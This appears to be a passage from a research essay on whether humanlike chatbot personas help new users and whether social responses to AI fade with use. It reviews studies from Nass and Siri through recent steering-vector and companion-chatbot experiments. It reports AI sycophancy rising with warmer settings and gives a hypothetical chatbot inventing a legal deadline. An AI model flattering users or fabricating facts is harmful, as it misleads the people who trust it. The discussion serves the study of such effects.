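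The list also leaves out impersonal products that disappeared over the same years. In *Defunct ATM/cash machine networks (remember Green Machine?)*, a message-board thread, people reminisce about machines called George, William Teller and Tillie, but also about MAC and TYME. Either kind of name could disappear because banks merged or because machines carried too many brands. Del Tonguette, a payments consultant, complained to Gibson in 2002 that a single cash machine might carry eight or nine network brands. If the impersonal names disappeared as often as the human ones, we can't infer from the loss of the human ones whether customers had outgrown them.

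A fair comparison would track what became of all the cash machines that banks introduced in the 1970s, with or without characters. It would exclude brands that ended in a merger. It would also record each machine's face, name and way of addressing customers separately, since Jeanie lost one of these and kept another.

### Shneiderman against Maes

In a 1993 magazine column, before Bob or Clippy existed, Shneiderman argued that humanlike machines were a passing phase. He called the intelligent machine an ancient and primitive fantasy, and wrote that most new technologies seem to go through a "childlike animistic phase". In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory twice, and the magazine *interactions* published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

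Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. Users of such a system act on visible objects, mostly by pointing, in quick, reversible steps whose results appear at once. He demonstrated it with FilmFinder, which showed about 1,500 films as coloured marks arranged by year and popularity. A user could drag a slider to exclude long films or press a button to keep only dramas, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films were left, their titles appeared.

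His best example came from juvenile justice records. When his team plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long each had waited for a treatment decision, they saw odd lines on the screen. They suspected a bug, but the lines turned out to be groups of young people brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. Shneiderman thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice. He also thought that people who could see and control what was happening would take responsibility for the result, whereas a humanlike agent would make it unclear who was responsible and deprive users of the feeling that they had done the job themselves.

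Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's preferences, take the initiative and keep working while the user does something else. In Kasbah, a marketplace her group had built, someone could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD for $12, go no lower than $9, and wait most of two months before cutting the price. She argued that the web was too big and changeable to lay out on a screen, that most new computer users had no training, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. She thought better controls wouldn't change this, and said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

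They disagreed much less about personas. Maes called it a misconception that agents have to be personified, and said that most agents were not personified and did not use natural language. She agreed with Shneiderman that the most successful agents so far were almost invisible. He was delighted, and reminded the audience that she had once written about agents as living entities with animated facial expressions. Maes replied that he was quoting separate research on synthetic characters.

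Delegating tasks to a program is therefore separate from giving it a persona. A program doesn't need a name or the word "I" to buy a plane ticket, and a chatbot can be excellent company even if it can't make purchases. The spread of AI agents since then doesn't show that people want agents to seem human.

### How the predictions look in 2026

Shneiderman's worst forecast was that the "anthropomorphic or social interface is not to be the future of computing", but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all converse in the first person. He was also too pessimistic about natural language, which he said had not been a success. In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026), he now proposes that users begin with a request in ordinary words and refine it with buttons, sliders and menus. He still wants to remove any suggestion of a humanlike agent, although the sample panel offers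 "Empathetic" as one of its tones.

His confidence in direct manipulation has held up better. People book flights, hotels and restaurant tables by choosing from visible options, and he cites these as successes in the 2026 paper. He was partly right about speech, which he expected to remain useful mainly when people's hands or eyes were busy. That fits a driver talking to Siri, but speech now also works for open-ended conversation. An audience member in 1997 predicted that nobody would be able to stop people from anthropomorphising a computer once it talked.

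Maes was right about delegation, but it took a long time. The organisers of CHI 97 conceded in *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997) that successful agents were then very rare. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes agents that now browse the web, edit files, send emails and run commands on a user's behalf. In her written statement for the debate, published in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes also said that direct manipulation would "have to give way" to some form of delegation, which has not happened. She was more accurate on stage, where she said that agents would complement good visual controls and that users must be able to bypass the agents.

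She also said that agents would succeed only if users could understand and control them. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) found that this was still a problem when 31 people tried two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had experience with agents of this kind. They generally managed the tasks, which were deliberately simple, such as planning a three-day holiday. But what the agents could do didn't match the participants' mental models. Participants also had to trust the agents before they had reason to, and the agents produced more communication than they could keep up with. Today's agents are more capable, but that alone doesn't let a user predict what an agent will do next. Experience with chatbots also may not carry over to agents, so people who have outgrown the persona in one product could be beginners again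 in another.

The two were closer on responsibility than they seemed in the debate. In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers recalls Maes telling Wired in 1995 that people would question who was responsible when an agent bought something they didn't want. When Rogers called her decades later, Maes was still optimistic about agents, but she thought that "extremely naive" engineers were neglecting how people would use them and that users trusted AI tools' answers when they shouldn't.

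Neither debater expected people to delegate tasks to software through conversation. Maes's successful agents worked in the background, whereas people gave Operator and Manus their instructions in a chat window. Both debaters judged natural-language interfaces by the products they knew. Shneiderman pointed out that Q&A and Lotus HAL, which let people question a database or run a spreadsheet in English, were already off the market. Their failure was a poor guide to what people would want from software that could understand them. Muller's point about poor service also applies to Bob and Clippy, since they could barely understand their users either.

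## What humanlike cues do for a new user

The argument for retiring the persona starts from the premise that it helps newcomers, which few people have disputed or tested. In an article on his site UX Tigers, Nielsen, who defends metaphors like the shopping cart, calls anthropomorphism a "cognitive bridge" because people can deal with an AI much as they already deal with one another. He reports that people in user tests gave chatbots roles to play, said "please" and "thank you", praised a good answer in the hope of getting more like it, or treated the chatbot as a friend, but he gives no figures. These habits show that people apply their social knowledge to chatbots, but not that doing so gets them better results.

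*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that humanlike cues make a system easier to use by letting people talk to it in familiar terms. It adds that the cues shouldn't promise more than the system can do, and it treats humanlikeness as something designers adjust to match the system's competence. Designers would adjust a temporary aid to match the user's competence instead. Under the paper's approach, a more capable model could reasonably become more humanlike, even for people who have used it for years.

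### From a greeting to a request

The theory in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) has three factors: the wish to make sense of things (effectance motivation), the need for connection (sociality motivation), and how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to apply (elicited agent knowledge).

*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which applies the theory to robots, explains why people start from what they know about humans. They acquire this rich knowledge early in life and fall back on it when they meet something less familiar. A humanlike shape, voice or gesture brings it to mind more easily. People also have a stronger wish to understand a machine when they feel anxious about what it will do, or when predicting its behavior matters to them.

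Humanlike cues can help new users see what to do next by drawing on what they know about people, much as the word "cart" helped early online shoppers by drawing on what they knew about shops. Suppose a tenant opens a chatbot for the first time because she wants her landlord to return a deposit, but she doesn't know what to type. The chatbot greets her and asks how it can help, which reminds her of an adviser, so she expects it to understand an ordinary sentence. She explains the problem, gets a draft letter and types "a bit firmer, please", and the chatbot revises the letter.

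The same knowledge can mislead her if she trusts the chatbot's fluent tone as she would an adviser's. If the letter quotes a legal deadline the chatbot made up, she may not discover the mistake until the landlord points it out.

The chatbot helped the tenant mostly because it could understand language. A program that had no name and never called itself "I" could have revised the letter just as well. The persona may have encouraged the tenant to try asking in ordinary words, but a few sample requests beside the text box might have done the same.

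The theory explains when people see a machine as humanlike. It doesn't imply that seeing it that way helps them use it, since a wrong explanation can satisfy the wish to understand as well as a right one. It also doesn't imply that the effect will disappear once the tenant understands how the chatbot behaves, because the greeting and the "I" can continue to remind the tenant of people for as long as the chatbot uses these cues.

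### Siri's jokes

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, described how this process went wrong with earlier voice assistants. Between November 2014 and February 2015 they interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Cortana. All but one had begun by playing with the assistant, for instance looking for jokes its programmers had hidden. The jokes gave people a reason to talk to their phones and some idea of what they could ask. One user, Mike, first thought of Siri as a toy, then found it could put things in his calendar and kept using it because it was easier.

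The humanlike features therefore got people started, but they also made the assistants seem more capable than they were. Denise was surprised that her assistant often failed to understand her, because it had "nailed the jokes". A scripted joke needs only the right trigger phrase, so it was a poor sign of how well the assistant would handle other requests. After a task had failed a few times, usually two to six, people decided what the assistant could do. Many went back to asking it only for simple things such as reminders.

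Users with the least technical knowledge tended to have the highest expectations. They were more likely to call Siri "he" or "she", and to blame themselves when it failed. People who knew more about the technology had lower expectations and were more forgiving. Viv, for example, had worked out that Siri was listening for keywords, so she could just say "weather". A temporary aid should be most useful to the least knowledgeable users, but Siri's manner seems to have misled them more than anyone else.

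Everyone in Luger and Sellen's study learned to speak to the assistants differently. They dropped unnecessary words, chose more specific terms and spoke more slowly. But this didn't seem to lower their expectations of the assistants' intelligence, and some still credited the assistant with a person's understanding. One user, Sarah, swore that Siri had once answered her sarcasm with sarcasm.

Google Now had less personality than Siri. Its users thought of it as a tool, and Luger and Sellen concluded that these users had more accurate expectations. This is weak evidence that a plain interface is better for beginners, because only five of the participants used Google Now, and two of them also used Siri. Rob, one of the five, already knew how hard speech recognition was. Emily, another, said that her expectations had always been high and that the product had never quite met them. Even with the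 plainer personality, Dan felt "lost" because Google Now could do so many things, and he wished it had given him a few examples.

The interviews also left out people who had given up early, since everyone had used an assistant regularly for at least a month. Poor technology caused much of the trouble. When Allan asked Siri about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, it offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". Today's chatbots handle follow-up questions like this easily, so a beginner who expects to be understood is now right much more often. New abilities can still create new misunderstandings, as happened when experienced chatbot users tried the agents Operator and Manus.

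### The same model with more humanlike cues

Siri and Google Now differ in more than their humanlike cues. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, avoided this problem by varying the cues on a single model, GPT-4o. Before varying them, the researchers studied how people saw the chatbot. They recruited 200 people in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. Each person chatted with it for about four minutes, in their own language, about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI and instructed the chatbot not to claim human characteristics.

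Even so, 68% of participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. The second figure probably overstates what people believed, because fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% the chatbot's understanding of their point of view, and 23% its speed. These percentages are rough, because an AI model sorted the answers and the two people who checked a sample often disagreed. Still, many participants seem to have called the chatbot humanlike because it was easy to talk to.

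For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two sets of cues. The first, "design characteristics", covered the chatbot's appearance and delivery. The more humanlike version had a human emoji and a local name, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The less humanlike version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a steady, neutral style. The second set, "conversational sociability", covered warmth, empathy, adapting to the user's personality and asking social follow-up questions. The less sociable version kept to the facts and the task. Participants rated how humanlike the chatbot was on a five-point scale, and the table shows how much higher each version scored than the plainest one.

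| | Factual conversation | Sociable conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Machinelike design | Baseline | +0.181 |
| Humanlike design | +0.204 | +0.386 |

Each set of cues raised the rating by a similar amount, and using both raised it by almost exactly the sum. An increase of 0.386 is modest on a five-point scale but statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). The cues had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was. That should reassure critics who fear that a friendly manner makes a system look cleverer than it is, as Siri's jokes apparently did. There is also no sign that newcomers learned anything from the cues about what the system could do.

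To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever a participant sent, and the AI decided how much to return. People sent almost the same number of points to the most and least humanlike versions. They sent more messages to the most humanlike version, but it also wrote more, and sociable chatbots ask more questions, so people may have sent the extra messages only to be polite. A beginner's extra messages could equally be a sign of learning or of off-topic chat.

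Results differed by country. The paper's abstract reports that the cues made the chatbot seem more humanlike everywhere, but the most humanlike version had a significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. In Brazil, humanlike cues made people more inclined to use the AI again, to see it as a friend and to say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but factual conversation reduced all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because only about 100 people per country used each version, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects. If the differences are real, a persona that encourages new users in Brazil could discourage them in Japan.

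The experiment is a limited test of whether a persona helps people start using a chatbot. Participants had no task to complete, so it couldn't measure whether a persona improved their performance. Even the plainest version was GPT-4o, which converses fluently by default, and people who found it easy to talk to may have had little to gain from a more humanlike one. In the earlier study, 76% said they would prefer an AI that was more humanlike than the one they had just used, but they might prefer such an AI even if it didn't help them.

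### Machine, tool or companion

Other people's descriptions of a chatbot may give a newcomer a mental model of it before she types anything. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested the effect of such descriptions on 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI. In November 2024, they randomly assigned each person to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator and the same basic explanation of how models learn from data.

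Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Their ratings were higher for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physical ones. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn their own conclusions about the others.

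Chen and colleagues report that the tool and machine videos made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted, but they report no such gain from the companion video. Confidence averaged 5.39 after the tool video and 5.15 after the machine video, compared with 4.70 among people who watched no video. People also trusted a model's output more after the tool video than after the companion video. An impersonal introduction can therefore reassure beginners, which weakens the case that they need a humanlike one. However, the tool video may have worked simply because it told people which tasks to try, and people who feel more confident may not be more competent.

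In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of how much people relied on a model's answers. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance. Half gave the wrong answer, and half contained a contradiction, such as saying that diving was possible and then that it was banned there.

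Overall, people agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. They agreed less often when Theta contradicted itself, and the drop was larger among those who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that describing a model as a machine may keep users more alert. But being alert to contradictions wouldn't necessarily have helped them here, because half of the contradictory responses still gave the right answer.

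Using Theta also changed what some participants believed. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who answered the questions first gave language models lower scores for cognitive capacities than those who rated the models first (5.41 against 5.83). The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video. Scores for emotional capacities didn't fall. This makes sense, because people who see a system contradict itself have a reason to doubt its reasoning, but they learn nothing from a factual quiz about whether it has feelings. If everyday use has the same effect, it may correct beginners' ideas about what a chatbot can do without changing their ideas about what it feels.

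Ratings of cognitive capacities also fell, from 5.58 among participants in November 2024 to 5.22 among those in August 2025, with no similar fall for emotional capacities. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. But they selected the first group partly by how much people said they knew about AI, and the second by how often people used language models, so some of the difference could come from the change in recruitment.

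### Beginners and experienced users

Researchers could test whether the persona is a temporary aid by giving beginners and experienced users the same tasks, with and without it. If beginners completed 70% of the tasks with the persona and 60% without it, while experienced users completed 85% either way, the persona would be working as a temporary aid. If both groups gained ten percentage points, experienced users would complete fewer tasks once it was removed. If neither group gained anything, the persona wouldn't be helping anyone with the tasks, even if people liked it.

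None of the experiments described here makes this comparison. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner but did not give participants a task. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment had a task, but Theta's manner was the same for everyone and none of them were experts. There is therefore better evidence that humanlike cues get people talking than that they help people complete tasks. Earlier research found that animated characters motivated learners and eased frustration, but these effects do not necessarily mean that people learn more.

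In their ten-country study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared people who had used AI a lot with people who had used it little, but only on how they saw the chatbot. They found no significant difference in anthropomorphism. If the impression of humanness wore off with use, the heavier users should see the chatbot as less humanlike. However, people who enjoy humanlike chatbots may also use them more, which could hide a decline within each person.

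A proper test would have to last longer than a four-minute chat, because the persona might help most in the first few minutes and mislead people weeks later. The test is also getting harder to run because more than a billion people now use AI systems. Researchers looking for true beginners will increasingly have to recruit children and adults who have avoided chatbots, and either group might react to a persona for reasons unrelated to inexperience.

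## Whether social responses to machines wear off

A chatbot's "I" can become a dead metaphor only if people stop responding to it as they would to a person. According to CASA, the theory that people automatically apply social rules to computers, they won't stop. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford University, reported that even "computer-sophisticated individuals" judged computers by social rules, such as the rule that praise from someone else is more believable than self-praise.

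Nass and his colleagues would take a solid finding about how people treat one another, replace one of the people with a computer and rerun the experiment, as Schechtman describes in an early challenge to the theory. If the results were similar, they concluded that people were treating the computer socially. This method doesn't show that people treat computers and humans equally. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants worked harder to impress or appease an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer.

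*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) explains why the theory predicts that people's social responses to computers don't change with experience. Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures, mostly other humans, showed rich social behavior. People therefore developed fast, automatic reactions to social cues, and a few decades of computing are too short for evolution to change them. On this view, a programmer would be as polite to a computer as a beginner is.

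Reeves and Nass distinguished social reactions to machines from anthropomorphism, which they considered a conscious belief that takes effort to keep up. An automatic reaction might persist even after people learn that such a belief is false and give it up. (In his 1992 talk, Nass had used the word "anthropomorphism" for the reactions.)

### The politeness experiment

The best-known evidence for CASA is a 1994 experiment. People tend to rate an interviewer's performance more kindly when she asks them herself than when someone else asks. Nass's team tested whether people would do the same for a computer. Stanford students used a computer that taught them 20 facts about American culture and then tested them. It displayed the same score to every student, eight correct answers out of 12, along with praise for its own teaching. The students then rated the computer's performance, either on that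 computer or on an identical one in another room.

The ten students who stayed at the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, and the ten who moved to the other one gave 4.5. The first group's answers were also more uniform, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of white lies. All the students used computers daily and many wrote their own programs, so the result seemed to support the claim that experience makes no difference.

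Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts. This time the average was 5.7 on both computers, and the answers varied about equally. Heyselaar concludes that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors, and suggests that the original effect depended on novelty. The students of the early 1990s knew email and word processing, but they weren't used to a computer that behaved socially.

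People may have grown used to computers. But an experiment with only 20 students can exaggerate an effect or find one that doesn't exist, so there may have been little to wear off. Heyselaar also suggests that people now assume computers are connected through the cloud, and were therefore polite to both computers. The ratings fit this explanation quite well. If people had stopped being polite, both ratings should have fallen towards 4.5, but both stayed close to the polite rating of 5.6. This evidence is only suggestive, because Dutch participants in 2022 could have rated the lesson differently from Stanford students for many other reasons.

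The experiment is also a poor test of a persona. The computer had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" and never said "I", because Nass's team wanted to avoid encouraging social behaviour. This design followed much of Shneiderman's 1993 advice. If students were polite to the computer anyway, removing "I" from a chatbot may not stop people from responding socially. Even if people are no longer polite to a computer like that one, they may still respond socially to a chatbot that says "I" and reacts to what they tell it.

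Heyselaar expects chatbots and robots to lose their social effect as well, possibly within a generation. This prediction relies on a pattern in earlier studies. Researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. It isn't obvious why a chatbot would have been familiar in 2003, or why robots would have stopped being novel between 2016 and 2021. Novelty can explain almost any mixed results if researchers decide which machines were novel after seeing the results. The theory still has supporters, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a "useful theoretical anchor" for research on politeness between people and machines.

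### Friendly wording and the label "AI"

*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) comes closer to testing a persona. It closely repeats a 2019 study of companies' chatbots that used a "conversational human voice", a personal and informal writing style. This style still gave people a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone, which in turn improved their opinion of the brand. But the effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

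We would expect smaller effects if people were getting used to friendly chatbots. But repeat studies often find smaller effects anyway, because striking results are more likely to be published in the first place. Chatbots had also changed between the two studies, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from the users.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine has a clearer effect. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) reports two experiments in which 492 people exchanged personal messages using a procedure designed to make strangers feel close quickly. When the researchers labelled the AI as human, participants felt closer to it than to real people in the deeper conversations, apparently because it disclosed more about itself. When the researchers labelled it as an AI, participants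 felt less close to it, but still somewhat close, probably because they were less motivated to engage with an AI.

Knowing that a chatbot is a machine therefore doesn't completely remove people's social response to it, at least in a first conversation. The remaining response might disappear over repeated conversations, but researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

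In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned half to discuss emotional and personal subjects and the other half to debate UK policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and, about a month later, answered more questions.

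All the chatbots ran on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers changed its manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it processed text. Adding the vector made the model "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have lived experiences, and showed an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five settings from −1 to +1, and each participant had the same setting throughout. The researchers preferred this method to written instructions because users can easily override instructions by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

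The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Response | Average difference | How the difference changed |
|---|---|---|
| Found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell |
| Felt sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose |
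| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change after the first week |

The engagement advantage of the relationship-seeking versions shrank by 62% between the first session and the twentieth. About half of this came from users getting used to their warmth, and the rest from users growing to like the cold versions more. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the 19 sessions after the first, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, or between three and four points. The cold versions' rise should encourage makers who are thinking of removing humanlike language. A maker who tests both styles in a single conversation will overestimate how much users will later prefer the warm one.

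The helpfulness result is harder to reconcile with the idea that humanlike personas are a temporary aid for new users, because the relationship-seeking versions were not noticeably more helpful at any stage. Although participants rated conversations rather than completing tasks, and many had probably used chatbots before, the benefit that faded was enjoyment, with no sign of an early practical benefit.

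### Sadness at the end of the week

Kirk and colleagues call the sadness "separation distress" and treat it as their main measure of attachment. It rose by 1.9 points a week on average across all versions, and faster when the model was more relationship-seeking. They compare this pattern to a distinction in addiction research between "liking" something and "wanting" more of it, in which people can go on wanting an experience they enjoy less and less.

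This evidence for growing attachment is weaker than it first appears. The study measured distress with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect sadness about the ending rather than steadily growing attachment. Losing paid work may also have made participants sad, but this applied to every version of the chatbot, so it can't explain the difference between the warm and cold versions.

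Other measures of attachment changed differently. The feeling of being understood fell over the month, and it fell faster with relationship-seeking versions. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review found personally meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but not enough evidence to call them true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. "Attachment" in these studies is therefore best understood as feeling close to a chatbot, relying on it or being sorry to lose it.

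Kirk and colleagues also gave participants the option of spending extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. We would expect the opposite if politeness to machines wore off with exposure, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or to a month of them. On average, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the others. Some may have been following the ordinary social rule of saying goodbye to someone you have talked to for a month.

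Participants varied widely. For 45% of them, liking and wanting rose together, and for 18% both fell. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without becoming sadder to lose it. The remaining 23% liked the chatbot less but wanted it more, which is the pattern that worries the researchers. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. So the persona seems to have made the pattern more common, but most of the people who showed it would probably have shown it with a colder chatbot too.

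A month of conversations with the relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health. These versions slightly improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

### A friend, a tool or a conscious being

On average, participants saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but those with relationship-seeking versions placed it 14.48 points closer to a friend. This difference was present when the researchers first asked, at the end of the first week, and did not change significantly through the fourth week, even though participants came to find these versions less exciting.

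Relationship-seeking versions also made AI in general seem 11 points more conscious. They increased the belief that AI really is conscious by about five points, although most participants still thought it wasn't. People who had talked to the chatbot only once showed no increase in this belief. Kirk and colleagues conclude that repeated conversations are needed to change people's beliefs about AI in general.

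The difference may also be due to timing. The four-week study asked people about the chatbot's consciousness on the day of their last conversation, whereas the single-conversation study asked a month afterwards. A single conversation might have changed people's beliefs for a day or a week before the effect faded. Either way, more conversation with a humanlike chatbot did not make people more sceptical that it had a mind, although the retirement argument's premise about learning suggests that it would.

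Besides using more humanlike language, the relationship-seeking versions were more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. In tests of the model, sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tried to 89% at the warmest, though both settings were more extreme than those they used with participants. Some of the apparent effect of a warm persona could therefore come from agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied sycophancy directly in five experiments with 3,075 people. Over three weeks, users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. Removing a chatbot's jokes and claimed feelings could still leave it too agreeable.

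### A persona that keeps changing

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and people reacted less well to the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel when a robot looks almost human.

The researchers also gave 100 prompts to each of 100 commercial and open models released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking the responses were on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the researchers' own chatbot at a setting of +0.28, which is closer to the most appealing setting than to neutral. An AI model did the scoring, so the exact size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

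This trend limits what we can learn from the four-week study, in which each person's chatbot stayed the same. Habituation occurs when a stimulus is repeated, but people who use ChatGPT for two years talk to a series of models with different manners. If each new model is warmer or funnier than the last, it may restore some of the enjoyment that had faded. Long-term users could then appear not to have habituated, even though they would have lost interest in any one version.

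### Closeness in the first week

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version could draw on earlier conversations, another had information from a survey the participant had filled in, and a third had no information about the participant and started afresh each day.

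People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about 0.15 points, and reported deeper and more intimate conversations. They also found it more competent and useful. These increases were about the same for all three versions, so people felt closer even to a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier sessions. The amount of personal information in people's messages also rose in every group, but it rose fastest among those whose chatbot had that memory.

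Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that people felt less understood as the weeks passed. But they first asked about this at the end of the first week, after five conversations, which is when Akbulut and colleagues asked for the last time. Closeness may grow for several days and then decline, which would fit both findings. The studies also used different questions and conversation topics, and a five-day study is too short to show whether the early growth would have continued.

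Akbulut and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they can't be sure that the conversations caused every change. People may become more open in any study once they know what to expect, and some of the later topics may have invited more personal answers. Still, the similar results for all three versions suggest that remembering personal details matters less to a relationship than talking regularly.

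### Companion chatbots

People use companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, for friendship, romance or role-play. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 people who already used one of these two products and had them talk to a new, plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. They then compared the participants' feelings about the new chatbot with their feelings about their own companion.

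In the first week, people rated the new chatbot much as they rated their own companions. By the second week they had become less enthusiastic, and the gap between the two had grown on 16 of 22 measures. The gap began to close in the third week. For attachment, on a seven-point scale, the new chatbot scored 0.30 points below people's own companions in the first week, 0.79 below in the second, 0.37 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth. A two-week study would have found only the decline, which researchers might have taken as evidence that attachment wears off.

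Attachment to the new chatbot recovered even though it had no elaborate character, which suggests that attachment doesn't require one. People still rated the chatbot as much less capable of feeling than their own companion. That fits the CASA claim that people can respond socially to a machine without believing it has feelings.

However, the chatbot was not entirely neutral. Its instructions described it as "an AI companion" that listened to people's stories, and it remembered earlier sessions. The participants were used to relationships with chatbots and may have carried their habits over to the new one. Only 84 of the 110 participants remained by the fourth week, so some of the recovery could also have come from less enthusiastic people dropping out.

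In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people who had not sought out a companion chatbot to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the assigned sessions ended, only 22% of those in the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey had kept chatting at all, compared with 62% who had kept playing the word games.

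This is strong evidence against the idea that a humanlike persona keeps most people who try it coming back. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made people say they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, but people often don't do what they say they will. Word games are a demanding comparison, since Wordle offers a new puzzle every day and many people play it for years. The researchers also asked the chatbot group not to disclose sensitive information, which may have kept the conversations superficial.

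People with a stronger desire for company at the start anthropomorphised Replika more, and the correlation was about as strong on day 21 (0.38) as on day 7 (0.34). Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory would predict this, because three weeks of practice can make a chatbot easier to understand without satisfying the need for connection. However, loneliness itself did not predict anthropomorphism.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe earlier studies with conflicting results. In 2021, Croes and Antheunis reported that 118 people grew less attracted to the chatbot Mitsuku, and disclosed less to it, over seven conversations in three weeks. In 2025, Chandra and colleagues found that people who talked to ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar chatbot about their lives for five weeks became more attached, though not more dependent. Mitsuku was an older system that relied on hand-written rules, so people may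 have tired of its limited conversation rather than its persona.

### What fades and what remains

The most consistent evidence of habituation is for novelty and enjoyment. After a few weeks, people find a warm, humanlike chatbot less engaging, and it affects their mood less. Attachment is less predictable. It can grow in the first few days, dip and recover, or fail to develop in someone who never wanted a companion. But no study of modern chatbots described here found that attachment faded the way enjoyment did, and once people see a chatbot as something of a friend, a month of use doesn't seem to change their minds.

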